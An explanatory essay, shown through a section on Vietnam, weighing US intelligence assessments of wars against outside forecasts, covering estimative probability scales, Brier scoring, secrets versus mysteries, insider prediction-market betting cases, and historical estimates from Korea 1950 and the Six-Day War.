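# Do US intelligence assessments of a war's likely outcome deserve more weight than outside analysis?

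## What is a US intelligence assessment of a war?

A US intelligence assessment is a written judgment by government analysts about something they cannot know for certain. The analysts work for agencies, known together as the intelligence community, that collect and study information about foreign countries, much of it secret. In wartime, they estimate how much of an enemy's force survives, whether its leaders will bargain, and how the fighting may end. Most of their papers are classified, so the public usually learns about them from officials' remarks or newspaper reports of leaks.

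Suppose a defence secretary tells reporters that, according to classified assessments, an enemy will have to give in within three months. Most scholars who follow the war expect it to last for years. A listener who cannot read the assessments has to decide how far to shift their own estimate towards three months. The agencies have satellite pictures, intercepted calls and informants that the scholars lack. But a war's outcome also depends partly on what intelligence analysts call mysteries, matters that nobody has settled yet and that no informant could report.

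The war that the US and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has produced intelligence assessments that can be compared with officials' public claims. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran's missile and drone programmes were being "overwhelmingly destroyed". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared this with a recent intelligence assessment, described by three people familiar with it, that more than half of Iran's missile launchers were still intact. Later, during a US blockade of Iran's ports, President Donald Trump argued that the US could end the war tomorrow if it wanted to. Egypt Independent, summarising a CNN report, described intelligence that Iran could endure up to four months of the blockade without completely destabilising its economy. Knowing what kinds of intelligence paper exist and who writes them helps in weighing claims like these.

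### Who writes assessments

Four intelligence bodies matter most in assessing wars. The CIA is independent of any department and writes for the president and his senior advisers. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, studies foreign armed forces for commanders and defence officials. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, which is much smaller, serves diplomats. The National Intelligence Council writes on behalf of the whole intelligence community. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks to coordinate the agencies. The Council's senior members, the national intelligence officers, each cover a region or subject and can direct the agencies to provide analytical support, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*.

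The National Intelligence Council's best-known product is the National Intelligence Estimate. Under the directive that governs the Council, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *A New DNI Directive on the National Intelligence Council*, these estimates contain the intelligence community's "authoritative written judgments". The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how they are produced. The relevant agencies first receive terms of reference, which set out the main issues and who will draft the estimate. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it, and then the agency heads and the Director consider the result. An agency that still disagrees can record its view in the text or in a footnote. The law requires these alternate views only "whenever the Council considers appropriate", so their absence does not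 necessarily mean that every agency agreed.

Readers who know only an assessment's main judgment can miss a more accurate dissent. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the main judgment was that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, but the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it did not see a compelling case for a comprehensive Iraqi effort to acquire nuclear weapons.

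Coordination takes time, though, and a war can change in the meantime. *Lessons from The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment* (2022), a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an example. The community's yearly public survey of threats for 2022 used information up to 21 January, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine. When the agency heads testified on it in March, they spent much of the hearing on a war that the written text treated as a possibility.

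A single agency can issue an assessment faster than several agencies can coordinate one, but it speaks only for itself. After US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the press obtained an early Defense Intelligence Agency paper that found less damage than Trump had claimed. Hegseth replied that the paper was, in its own words, "preliminary" and "low-confidence", as WBHM reported in *Pentagon chief*. CIA Director John Ratcliffe then issued a statement that the programme was "severely damaged" and would take years to rebuild. Newspapers could fairly call either one US intelligence, but neither was a coordinated estimate.

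Commanders also make forecasts, but they draw on different knowledge. Intelligence agencies study foreign forces and largely leave the condition of American forces to the Pentagon, though a war's outcome depends on both. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that military leaders had warned Hegseth about the strain of the Iran operation, then six months old. One person familiar with their view described it as "too much for too long". That judgment concerns American ships, crews and munitions, so it could be right even if every estimate of Iran were wrong. Commanders also have a stake in the result, since they are forecasting their own performance.

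The last kind is a politician's paraphrase. A minister or president who cites "the intelligence" seldom mentions which agency wrote the paper, when, how sure its analysts were or who disagreed. Hegseth's "overwhelmingly destroyed" may have been based on a damage assessment, but a listener has no way to tell.

Coordinated papers have also become scarcer. ODNI's staff fell from about 2,000 in January 2025 to little more than half that by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026), and about 20 people left the Council, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. In November Reuters reported, in a story that The Jerusalem Post carried as *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council, leaving fewer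 reports that combined the agencies' views on subjects including Iran. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in the Council's process. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026), published three weeks later, described the CIA as still reluctant to lend the Council staff. The new Director, Jay Clayton, has been asking some of the people his predecessors let go to return, according to an NBC News report that Political Wire excerpted in *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). For now, readers have less reason than in earlier years to assume that several agencies debated an "intelligence assessment" of the Iran war.

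### What "likely" means

In 1951 the US intelligence community estimated that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who soon afterwards took charge of national estimates at the CIA, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

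ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, now requires analysts who express a probability in words to choose from a fixed scale with two parallel sets of terms.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
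| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are wider than ordinary speech would suggest. If analysts write that an army will "likely" win, they leave a 20% to 45% chance that it will not. In July 2026, US analysts judged that American strikes were unlikely to make Iran's government soften its negotiating position, according to a Washington Post report that Asharq Al-Awsat summarised in *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). If the officials who described the assessment kept its wording, the analysts still saw a 20% to 45% chance that the strikes would soften it.

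A writer with experience of intelligence work argues in The Cipher Brief that analysts rarely use the official probability scale, partly because much of their best work goes out in quick emails and phone calls. The same writer defines "unlikely" as under 30 percent, but on the official scale it runs up to 45 percent. The writer also treats "likely" as stronger than "probable", although the two are synonyms on the scale. So a probability word in a leaked email or a spoken briefing may not have its official meaning.

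Assessments distinguish the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. Someone who has examined a coin can put heads at 50% with high confidence. She might also give each side a 50% chance in a match between two teams she has never heard of, but with low confidence, and she should be ready to change that number as soon as she learns anything about the players. ODNI's standards bar analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers kept confusing them.

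The directive does not define high, moderate and low confidence, so agencies define them in their own ways. All of them stress the quality of the sources, and some also count the assumptions involved or the difficulty of the question. For forecasts of war, there is often little collected intelligence, and analysts rely more on experience. A CSIS commentary discusses the agencies' view in March 2022 that sending fighter jets to Ukraine might provoke Russia more than sending anti-tank weapons. That view drew more on years of watching Russian officials than on collected intelligence about what Vladimir Putin would do, and the commentary argues that such judgments need a clear confidence level. Outside specialists have also spent years watching Russian officials, so the agencies' special access counts for less when a forecast rests mainly on such experience.

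### Four questions about one war

An assessment of a war may address any of several questions that people tend to confuse. Whether a war will start depends largely on one government's decision, and preparations for a big invasion are hard to hide. Who will win the fighting depends on weapons, numbers, skill and the will to fight, meaning how ready soldiers, leaders and the population are to go on. How long the war will last depends on when both sides would rather stop than continue, and a side may still want to continue when it is losing every battle. What political order will follow depends on who can govern the place afterwards.

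A forecaster can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In January 2022, US agencies assessed that Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine, with well over 100,000 troops near the border. At a hearing that March, senators from both parties praised them for this assessment. The agency heads said at the same hearing that any attempt to install a pro-Russian puppet government would be futile, because Ukrainians would mount a "persistent and significant insurgency". This second forecast was about political order, and it applied only if Russia held enough of the country to install a government. The agencies had earned credit for judging Russia's preparations, and a listener could easily have extended that credit to the second forecast.

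US judgments about the Iran war were similarly varied. *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (Ynet, 2026) reports that officials told Trump before the war that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz and attack American troops, and that its government might survive an attempt to topple it. The first two warnings concern how Iran would fight, and the third concerns who would govern it. Hegseth said on 2 March that the war was "not endless" but that he "would never hang a time frame" on it, according to *Hegseth Denies That Iran Campaign Will Turn Into Endless War* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). By July, agency analysts had concluded that the United States and Iran were for now stuck in an indefinite limbo between peace and war.

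Many of the assessments that reach the news answer none of the four questions. An estimate that half of Iran's launchers survive, for example, describes the present. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (2014), by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, would still count it as an estimate, because the paper uses the term for any published assessment of uncertainty, about existing affairs as well as the future. Satellites and intercepts are well suited to counting launchers. Using that count to forecast how the war will end requires further assumptions, about Iranian and American politics among other things, and an agency may know little more about those than a good newspaper does.

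### Outside analysts, and how to score anyone

Outside analysis here means forecasts made without access to classified information, whether by scholars, think tanks, journalists, forecasting groups or markets. Outsiders can still contribute to inside analysis. The U.S. Code's section on the *National Intelligence Council* allows the Council to include experts from the private sector, and ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* page lists consulting academics and business among the Council's core missions. When a journalist reports a leaked estimate, the estimate is still inside analysis, but any forecast she adds is outside analysis.

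Prediction markets and prediction polls are two common ways to combine many people's forecasts. A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar on a ceasefire by June sells for 30 cents, observers read the price as a probability of about 30%. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly, and a formula combines them, perhaps giving more weight to people with better records. Either method can be used inside or outside government. From 2010 to 2020, the US government ran a play-money market on a classified network for people with clearances.

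Comparing forecasters takes a score. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Imagine an analyst who makes three forecasts about an invasion:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
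|---|---|---|---|
| The capital falls within a month | 0.8 | No (0) | 0.64 |
| The war lasts more than a year | 0.7 | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| The government collapses within six months | 0.1 | No (0) | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.74, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time. The analyst was on the right side twice out of three, but squaring makes confident mistakes count heavily, and the miss on the capital cancelled out the gains from the other two forecasts. If the analyst had put the probability of the capital's fall at 0.6, the score would have improved to about 0.15.

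Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the things a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% occur. Three forecasts are far too few to check this, and calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose 20 of 100 wars end within a year. A forecaster who gives every war a 20% chance of ending that soon is repeating the base rate, the frequency of the outcome in comparable cases. He is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16, but his forecasts don't distinguish one war from another. A second forecaster gives 60% to the 20 wars that do end early and 10% to the rest. She is poorly calibrated, because everything she puts at 60% happens and nothing she puts at 10% does, but her Brier score is better, at 0.04.

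Scoring an intelligence assessment also means turning its words into numbers. The official range for "likely" is 55 to 80 percent, so if analysts call an outcome "likely" and it happens, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome could be anything from about 0.20 to 0.04. The scorer has to pick a probability within the range, usually the midpoint.

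## What can secret information reveal about how a war will end?

Secret information helps a forecaster when the answer to a question already exists and somebody is hiding it. In *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had recently chaired the National Intelligence Council, distinguished secrets from mysteries for a commission on the intelligence agencies. He said the size of the warhead on a Soviet missile was a secret that a spy could steal, but whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later was a mystery that no spy could solve, because Yeltsin didn't know the answer himself.

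Gregory Treverton, who chaired the Council two decades later, distinguished puzzles from mysteries. More facts can solve a puzzle, but the answer to a mystery depends on the interaction of many things, some of which haven't happened yet.

No one can know for certain how a war will end, but many of the facts that will shape the outcome already exist, such as an army's orders, its fuel supplies and its allies' promises or refusals to help. A forecaster with access to secret information can learn some of these facts but has to guess at the rest, so access is more useful when the facts it reveals are the ones that decide the war.

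### What spies and satellites can reach

The table is a rough guide to how well intercepted communications, satellite pictures and human informants reach the things that commonly decide wars.

| What the outcome depends on | Interception | Satellites | Human sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders already issued | Often | Only the movements that follow | Sometimes, but often too late |
| Deployments | Yes | Yes, very well | In places |
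| Stocks of weapons and fuel | In part | What is above ground | Yes, with a source in the supply system |
| War plans | Sometimes | Only the preparations | Sometimes, and in detail |
| Leaders' private views | Sometimes | No | Sometimes, usually second-hand |
| Morale | Samples, from soldiers' calls | No | Samples, from deserters and prisoners |
| Adaptation in battle | Once it has begun | Once it has begun | Once it has begun |
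| Help from allies | Promises and talks | Shipments | Promises and talks |
| Decisions not yet taken | No | No | No |

Secret collection is best at revealing deployments, but outsiders have been catching up because anyone can now buy satellite pictures of tanks parked in a field. Orders remain much harder for outsiders to see. An analyst who has an intercepted order to attack on Thursday has about the best evidence available that the attack will probably happen, but very little evidence of whether it will succeed.

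Stockpiles matter more the longer a war lasts. Armies bury and scatter what they can, so any count is partly guesswork, and forecasting how long supplies will last also requires estimating a rate of use that depends on future fighting. The reported judgment that Iran could endure up to four months of blockade probably depended on both Iran's resources and its people's tolerance for hardship. Analysts may well have had secret figures for Iran's oil storage or foreign currency, but even Iran's own leaders did not yet know how much hardship Iranians would put up with.

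A stolen war plan records what the attacker's planners hope will happen, but the outcome also depends on the defender. The plan can look like a forecast because it contains dates and objectives and comes from the people who know the attacking army best.

Leaders' private views are perhaps the most tempting kind of secret information. If an agency overhears a president telling an aide the lowest terms he would accept, it may learn something that most of his own ministers don't know. How useful the remark is for predicting the war's end depends on whether he meant it and whether he changes his mind after the next defeat or delivery of weapons.

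Soldiers often don't know how they will behave under attack until it comes, so even a good sample of their intercepted phone calls is an uncertain guide to morale. US agencies misjudged Ukrainians' will to fight in 2022 despite having excellent information about the Russian army. Adaptation is harder still to foresee. An army that is losing tanks to drones will look for new tactics, but an agency can't intercept plans for them until somebody thinks of them. An agency may also know exactly what aid an ally has promised and shipped without knowing how the ally's parliament will vote on next year's funding.

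When nobody can know the answer, analysts' judgments depend more on which agency they work for. Nye told the commission that in perhaps eight cases out of ten the State Department's analysts were more optimistic, the Defense Intelligence Agency's more pessimistic and the CIA's somewhere between. Diplomats look for signs of hope, generals want to know the worst they might face, and the analysts who serve them shade their judgments accordingly. Nye did not think that policymakers had corrupted the analysts. He wanted several agencies to analyse the same mysteries, partly to offset these differences. Anyone who relies on a single agency's forecast of how a war will end also gets that agency's usual bias.

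### Why the advantage shrinks with time

Suppose an agency learns an enemy's plan, and each month there is a 10% chance that events make the plan obsolete. The plan is 28% likely to still be in force after a year (0.9¹²) and 8% likely after two years. The agency's advantage over people who never saw the plan shrinks in the same way.

Outsiders' best evidence stays useful longer than secret information does. Knowing how long wars between states have usually lasted, for example, will help a forecaster next year as much as it does today. Insiders can use this evidence too, so an insider who does is never worse informed than an outsider. But her secret information may add little to a forecast two years ahead.

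The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the true rate varies widely between secrets. An order can expire in days, but arms factories take years to build, so a secret estimate of shell production may be more useful for forecasting a war's second year than its first week. Political events can quickly change even facts that usually change slowly. Nye gave the example of Iran's nuclear programme. An analyst could have estimated that Iran, relying on its own resources, would need about ten years to make a weapon. When the Soviet Union broke up, nuclear material and expertise might have become available on black markets, so the analyst would have had to revise the estimate drastically.

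### Soldiers who bet on their own operations

Some of the best evidence that classified information can beat public forecasts comes from recent criminal cases. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market*, he helped plan and carry out the raid from about 8 December 2025. Around 26 December he opened an account on Polymarket, a prediction market, and he started betting the next day. He made about 13 bets totalling roughly $33,034, all predicting that by 31 January US forces would be in Venezuela, Maduro would be out, the US would invade or Trump would invoke war powers. US forces seized Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly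 made about $409,881 in profit.

Those sums show roughly how much the information was worth. A winning Polymarket contract pays one dollar, so to turn $33,000 into some $443,000, Van Dyke must have paid an average of no more than about 7.5 cents per contract. Traders relying on public information therefore put the chance of these events at roughly 7% or less a week before the raid. Someone who had spent weeks preparing the raid could reasonably have put the chance far higher.

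Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial opened on 8 December. His lawyer told the jury that Van Dyke had not used nonpublic information and that nobody had yet ordered Maduro's capture when he placed the bets, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026). Whatever the jury decides, the timing of the order matters for forecasting. If the lawyer is right about it, even a man who knew the plan could not have been certain that the president would approve it, though knowing that the preparations were serious would still have helped him a lot in predicting the capture.

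Israeli prosecutors brought a similar case in February 2026 against an air force reservist and a civilian. According to the indictment, they won $152,331 from bets around the time of Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran, JNS's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet* reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* reports that investigators suspected reservists of betting on the timing of operations. Prosecutors charged another air force officer in May, and the authorities arrested a major in August. That month, NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that US authorities were preparing to charge a second American serviceman, who may have made more than $1 million from bets on operations in Iran and Venezuela.

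These cases concern what a military was about to do, and when. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan and now Director of National Intelligence, did say that Van Dyke had bet on the "timing and outcome of that very operation", and the contract on Maduro's removal depended on the raid succeeding. But the outcome of a one-night raid is much easier to foresee than the outcome of a war. All of Van Dyke's contracts expired at the end of January, and his access to classified information would not have let him predict who would be governing Venezuela a year later.

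Other evidence of insider betting is weaker. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* reported a firm's finding that suspected insiders had won 98% of their bets on the Iran war. Winning nearly every bet can itself make an account look suspicious, so the way the firm chose the accounts may have raised that figure.

Traders also bet on how the Iran war would end, which no briefing could have told them. On 2 March, two days after the first strikes, they put the chance of the war being over by the end of the month at 46%, according to Globes' *Polymarket punters predict when the war might end*. They gave the Iranian regime a 42% chance of falling by 30 June, but it survived past that date. The chance they gave a ceasefire by 6 March had dropped from 28% to 7% in a single day.

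How a war will end can change from a mystery to a secret once leaders have agreed on terms and are waiting to announce them. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Associated Press, reported that new accounts placed several large bets on a US-Iranian ceasefire shortly before Trump announced it. If those traders were insiders, they had a forecast that no outsider could match, but it was useful only for the short time before the announcement.

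Betting can also reveal secrets to outsiders. In an October memo barring Pentagon staff from betting on nonpublic information, Hegseth warned that "our enemies watch movements in these markets" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth warns troops against using military information for gambling, prediction market bets*). Outside forecasters watch them too, and the prices may already reflect some inside knowledge. But nobody can tell from a price why a given trader bought, as a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out.

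### The side that estimates leave out

If the charges are true, Van Dyke and the Israeli reservist profited from secrets about their own armed forces. Intelligence estimates contain few secrets of that kind because they concern foreign countries. By long convention, analysts also don't judge American policy or predict what the president will do.

Nye said that when he was a Pentagon official, he and his colleagues told intelligence analysts which policy they were leaning toward and asked whether it would lead to disaster. They did not ask the analysts what the policy should be. The analysts' answer was a forecast conditional on the US doing what the officials had described. In *Estimative Intelligence*, Hal Ford includes such forecasts in the purposes of an estimate, one of which is to judge how trends might change if particular events occur.

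A conditional forecast gives the overall chance of an outcome only when combined with an estimate of how likely the condition is. For example, analysts might give an ally an 80% chance of holding out for a year if American weapons keep arriving and a 20% chance if they stop. The ally's overall chance is then 74% if the weapons are 90% likely to continue, but 50% if they are only 50% likely to. Secret information from abroad may have improved the analysts' two estimates, but Congress and the president decide whether deliveries continue, and the analysts don't estimate the likelihood of that. Outsiders such as newspaper columnists and traders are free to do so.

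For example, in the first days of the war with Iran, Trump told the Daily Mail that the campaign was "a four-week process", Globes reported. Traders could judge whether he would keep to that, and their prices implied a slightly less than even chance that the war would end within the month. An intelligence officer in his administration could hardly have written down the odds that the president would miss his own deadline.

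Officials who read a conditional forecast can judge better than the public whether its conditions will hold, because they know more about what the US intends. People who hear only that US intelligence agencies expect an ally to hold out may never learn that the forecast assumed deliveries the government was thinking of stopping. This advantage is greatest in wars the US is fighting or supplying, which are also the wars in which American officials have most reason to ask for the public's trust.

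### How much is already public?

George Kennan, the diplomat behind the US policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in The New York Times in 1997 that "something upward of 95 percent" of what the US needed to know about foreign countries could come from careful study of open sources. He was writing about foreign affairs in general and gave no count to support the figure. He also allowed that the government might need to get through another country's secrecy in very small areas. The sources he had in mind were American libraries and archives, which don't hold information such as the position of an enemy's reserves in wartime.

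Nye's figures were just as rough, but he varied them by subject. He supposed that open sources might supply 80% of the answer to a mystery and secret ones 20%. The secret share might be 90% for questions about North Korea and only 10% for the environment or AIDS. He also thought secret information mattered a great deal for questions about the spread of nuclear weapons. Warren Rudman, a former senator and the commission's vice chairman, told Nye that the information outside specialists had given in Intelligence Committee hearings and elsewhere was "frankly the most valuable we received".

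None of these claims measures accuracy. A forecaster can have 95% of the relevant facts without having seen the order to invade. The percentages are more persuasive for forecasts of how a war will end, because a single document could seldom settle that question. Nye compared the agencies to people doing a jigsaw who had stolen some very good pieces but often had trouble seeing the picture on the box, which open sources frequently supplied.

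He also acknowledged that estimates save officials time. He said he was usually two or three weeks behind on The Economist, and that a good analyst could summarize such reading and add secret "nuggets." This helps someone with five minutes before a staff meeting, but it gives a member of the public who has already read the magazine no reason to defer to the estimate.

### Are intelligence failures inevitable?

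Analysts can have relevant secret information and still misread it, or their leaders can ignore them. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, concluded that intelligence failures are inevitable. He argued that evidence is ambiguous, analysts are ambivalent about it, and the reforms that follow a failure lose their effect over time. He blamed the major failures mainly on leaders' psychology and much less on analysts who missed relevant data. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates. His argument covers both warnings of attack and what he called operational evaluation, which includes judging whether a military campaign is working.

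Betts thought that most proposed cures for intelligence failures were either impractical or likely to create new problems. In his notes, he describes how US officials went wrong in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly because they concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. Before the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, officials made the opposite mistake, disregarding warning signs because finished analysis had played down the chance of war. A rule to trust finished analysis would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second. Being wrong once can also make it harder for someone to persuade others when they are right. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility after the command judged an attack more likely in May 1973 and none came, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October.

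The usual reply is that some failures are avoidable even if failure in general is not. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that the authorities prevented. He found that prevention depended on precise, tactical warning and on leaders who were willing to listen. That is a fairly good answer to Betts on surprise attacks, where there is a plot to uncover, but it doesn't carry over well to a war's outcome, because nobody has yet made most of the choices that a precise warning would have to describe. The agencies can still avoid certain errors, such as sounding surer than they are or leaving out which American policy a forecast assumes.

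Betts also quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on a problem that complicates any attempt to measure analysts' accuracy. If analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because he has lost the advantage of surprise, their correct warning looks like a false alarm. Similarly, analysts who tell a president during a war that his strategy will fail may persuade him to change it, and then the defeat they forecast never happens.

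## How good were the estimates from Korea to the 1991 Gulf War?

The US government has declassified many of its older estimates, so historians can compare them with what happened and with what outsiders predicted at the time. The results varied widely across six cases between 1950 and 1991.

### Korea, 1950

In October 1950, as an American-led United Nations army chased the defeated North Korean army towards China, President Harry Truman wanted to know whether the Chinese would join the war. The CIA answered in *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), a set of estimates dated 12 October. It and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force agreed that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union had decided on a global war. They thought China feared a war with the United States and that the best time to intervene had passed.

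Large Chinese units began crossing the border a day or two later. Cohen's *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (1988) puts the number of Chinese soldiers in Korea at about 180,000 by the end of the month. A national estimate in early November, the CIA's *Chinese Communist Intervention in Korea* (1950), put the number at 30,000 to 40,000. On 24 November the agencies predicted that China would hold its ground in North Korea, build up its forces across the border, and use intimidation and diplomacy to try to get the UN to leave. Two nights later about 300,000 Chinese troops attacked, and over the next two months they drove the UN army back about 200 miles.

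The agencies had plenty of secret information. *COMINT and the PRC Intervention in the Korean War*, an internal history by Vanderpool that the National Security Agency has released, describes how American codebreakers traced Chinese army units moving north from the spring of 1950 by reading ordinary telegrams that mentioned them. On 21 October they reported twenty troop trains heading from Shanghai towards Manchuria, the Chinese region next to Korea. In November they learned that Shanghai was sending 30,000 maps of Korea to the border. Army intelligence had assumed about 1,000 maps per division, which implied thirty divisions, the number that attacked. NSA's *SIGINT Against the Chinese* notes that the map report changed few minds, if any.

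Analysts found an innocent explanation for almost every sign that China would enter the war. The CIA thought that rail congestion in eastern China meant troop movements, but a military committee blamed a train wreck. When Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned through India's ambassador that China would fight if American troops entered North Korea, analysts suspected a bluff. In a once-secret study (CIA 1955), the CIA's historians counted more than 500 relevant reports that the agency had collected from its own sources between July and November. They concluded that analysts had misread the signs mainly by misjudging Soviet strategy. The analysts assumed that Moscow would decide whether China intervened and would not risk a world war.

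The analysts were partly right about Moscow. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) recounts that Stalin told Mao Zedong on 8 October that he could not provide the air cover Mao wanted, and asked him to avoid a large offensive. The Chinese leadership had already voted for war, but it didn't decide to go ahead without Soviet support until 13 October, the day after the American estimate. A spy in Beijing on the 12th could have reported only that the leaders were leaning towards war. By 24 November, though, the analysts could no longer point to Chinese indecision, because most of the Chinese army they were trying to count was already in Korea.

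Outsiders did no better. In a 6 October column carried by *The Charlotte News*, the journalist Joseph Alsop argued from Tokyo that China or Russia would be insane to intervene now, since either could have tipped the balance two months earlier. Intelligence analysts gave much the same reason a week later. Rose thinks that the anti-communist mood in Washington had silenced American scholars of China, who might have explained that Beijing would not let Moscow decide its interests. In early November, the most accurate forecast inside the government came from Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's China office. He expected a large intervention, and he relied heavily on China's domestic propaganda and communist ideology, which anybody could study. Cohen judges that Chinese radio broadcasts were sometimes as informative about China's aims as any secret agent.

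Cohen considers a different error more serious than the one about intentions. General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence staff in Tokyo assumed the Chinese army was a larger, worse-equipped version of the North Korean army, which American air power had helped to defeat. The Chinese fought differently. They attacked at night, slipped around American positions and needed fewer supplies. They had no radios below the regiment, so American interceptors had little to hear.

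The estimate of 24 November was badly wrong about the next few days but fairly close on the war's final result. The agencies wrote that China could not drive the UN off the peninsula but could force it into "prolonged and inconclusive operations". A month later, with the army in retreat, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur that the Chinese appeared able to force him out of Korea. But the war ended in 1953 with the armies close to where the fighting had begun.

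### The Six-Day War, 1967

Analysts had a much easier question in May 1967, after Egypt closed Israel's only sea route to the south. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to know who would win a war if the US stayed out. Robarge (2005), the CIA's chief historian, explains in *Getting it Right* that the agency could answer within four hours because its staff had kept a running log of both sides' forces for months. In a paper of 23 May, the agency judged that Israel could defend itself against Arab attacks on all fronts at once, or hold any three fronts while mounting a major offensive on the fourth.

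Two days later Israel sent Washington an estimate by its intelligence service, the Mossad, that the Arab armies badly outgunned Israel's. CIA analysts rejected it in five hours, writing that it was probably a gambit to get weapons and public backing from the US, and that it wasn't what the Israelis would tell their own leaders. Johnson ordered the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to recheck the work. On 26 May CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts judged that Israeli armour could break Egypt's forward lines in the Sinai desert within "several" days. Israel attacked on 5 June, reached the Suez Canal within four days and stopped fighting on 10 June, having beaten Egypt, Jordan and Syria.

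Drafts of the 26 May paper estimated that the Israelis would need seven to nine days to reach the canal, about twice as long as they took. The agencies removed the figure while coordinating the text, which made the paper less precise but, in hindsight, harder to fault. Later accounts have overstated its precision. The Defense Intelligence Agency's history page (DIA) credits the paper with forecasting both the day the war would begin and the day it would end. Helms did warn Johnson on 2 June that Israel would probably attack within days, but he based that warning on a meeting he had just had with the head of the Mossad, according to Brookings' *The CIA's Overlooked Intelligence Victory in the 1967 War*.

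People in the West, by contrast, often portrayed Israel as a vulnerable David among Arab Goliaths, according to History News Network. Siman-Tov and Even (2018) found in *The Six Day War* that Israel's own intelligence assessments shifted drastically before the fighting. An article the CIA released in 2016 describes how reports from Israeli officials had fed American fears that Egypt and the Soviet Union were plotting together to attack Israel. An outsider who trusted Israel as the best-informed foreign source would therefore have been misled. The CIA could check Israel's gloomy claims against its own counts of tanks and aircraft. Of the six cases, this is probably the clearest in which access improved a forecast of how a war would go.

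Robarge gives several reasons for the success: officials asked one basic question, analysts had reliable military statistics, and the outcome was known in about three weeks. Few war forecasts are made under all of these conditions.

### Vietnam

The agencies argued with each other over Vietnam for years, and civilian analysts were usually more pessimistic than the generals. According to the CIA's preface to a study by Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, the agency's headquarters had thought the French would almost certainly fail in Vietnam, and its assessments stayed more doubtful than those of American policymakers as the US commitment grew. Ford's article *Why CIA Analysts Were So Doubtful About Vietnam* opens with a report by an American who travelled around the north of the country in the 1940s and judged the will to fight by observation. The American found that every village flew the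 flag of the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, and that the villagers did not expect to win independence in a day.

Estimators' doubts were sometimes removed during drafting. In February 1963 CIA estimators drafted a pessimistic paper on South Vietnam. The director, John McCone, sent it back after military and policy officials objected. In the version issued in April, the agencies judged that the communists' progress had been "blunted" and that the situation was improving. Within weeks Buddhist protests shook the South Vietnamese government, and in November its own generals overthrew it.

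Accurate pessimistic estimates often had no effect on policy. Robarge retells a complaint by R. Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analysis under Johnson. The White House asked for a study of a plan to escalate the Vietnam War, Smith's staff concluded that the gain was not worth the cost, and Johnson announced the next day that he would go ahead.

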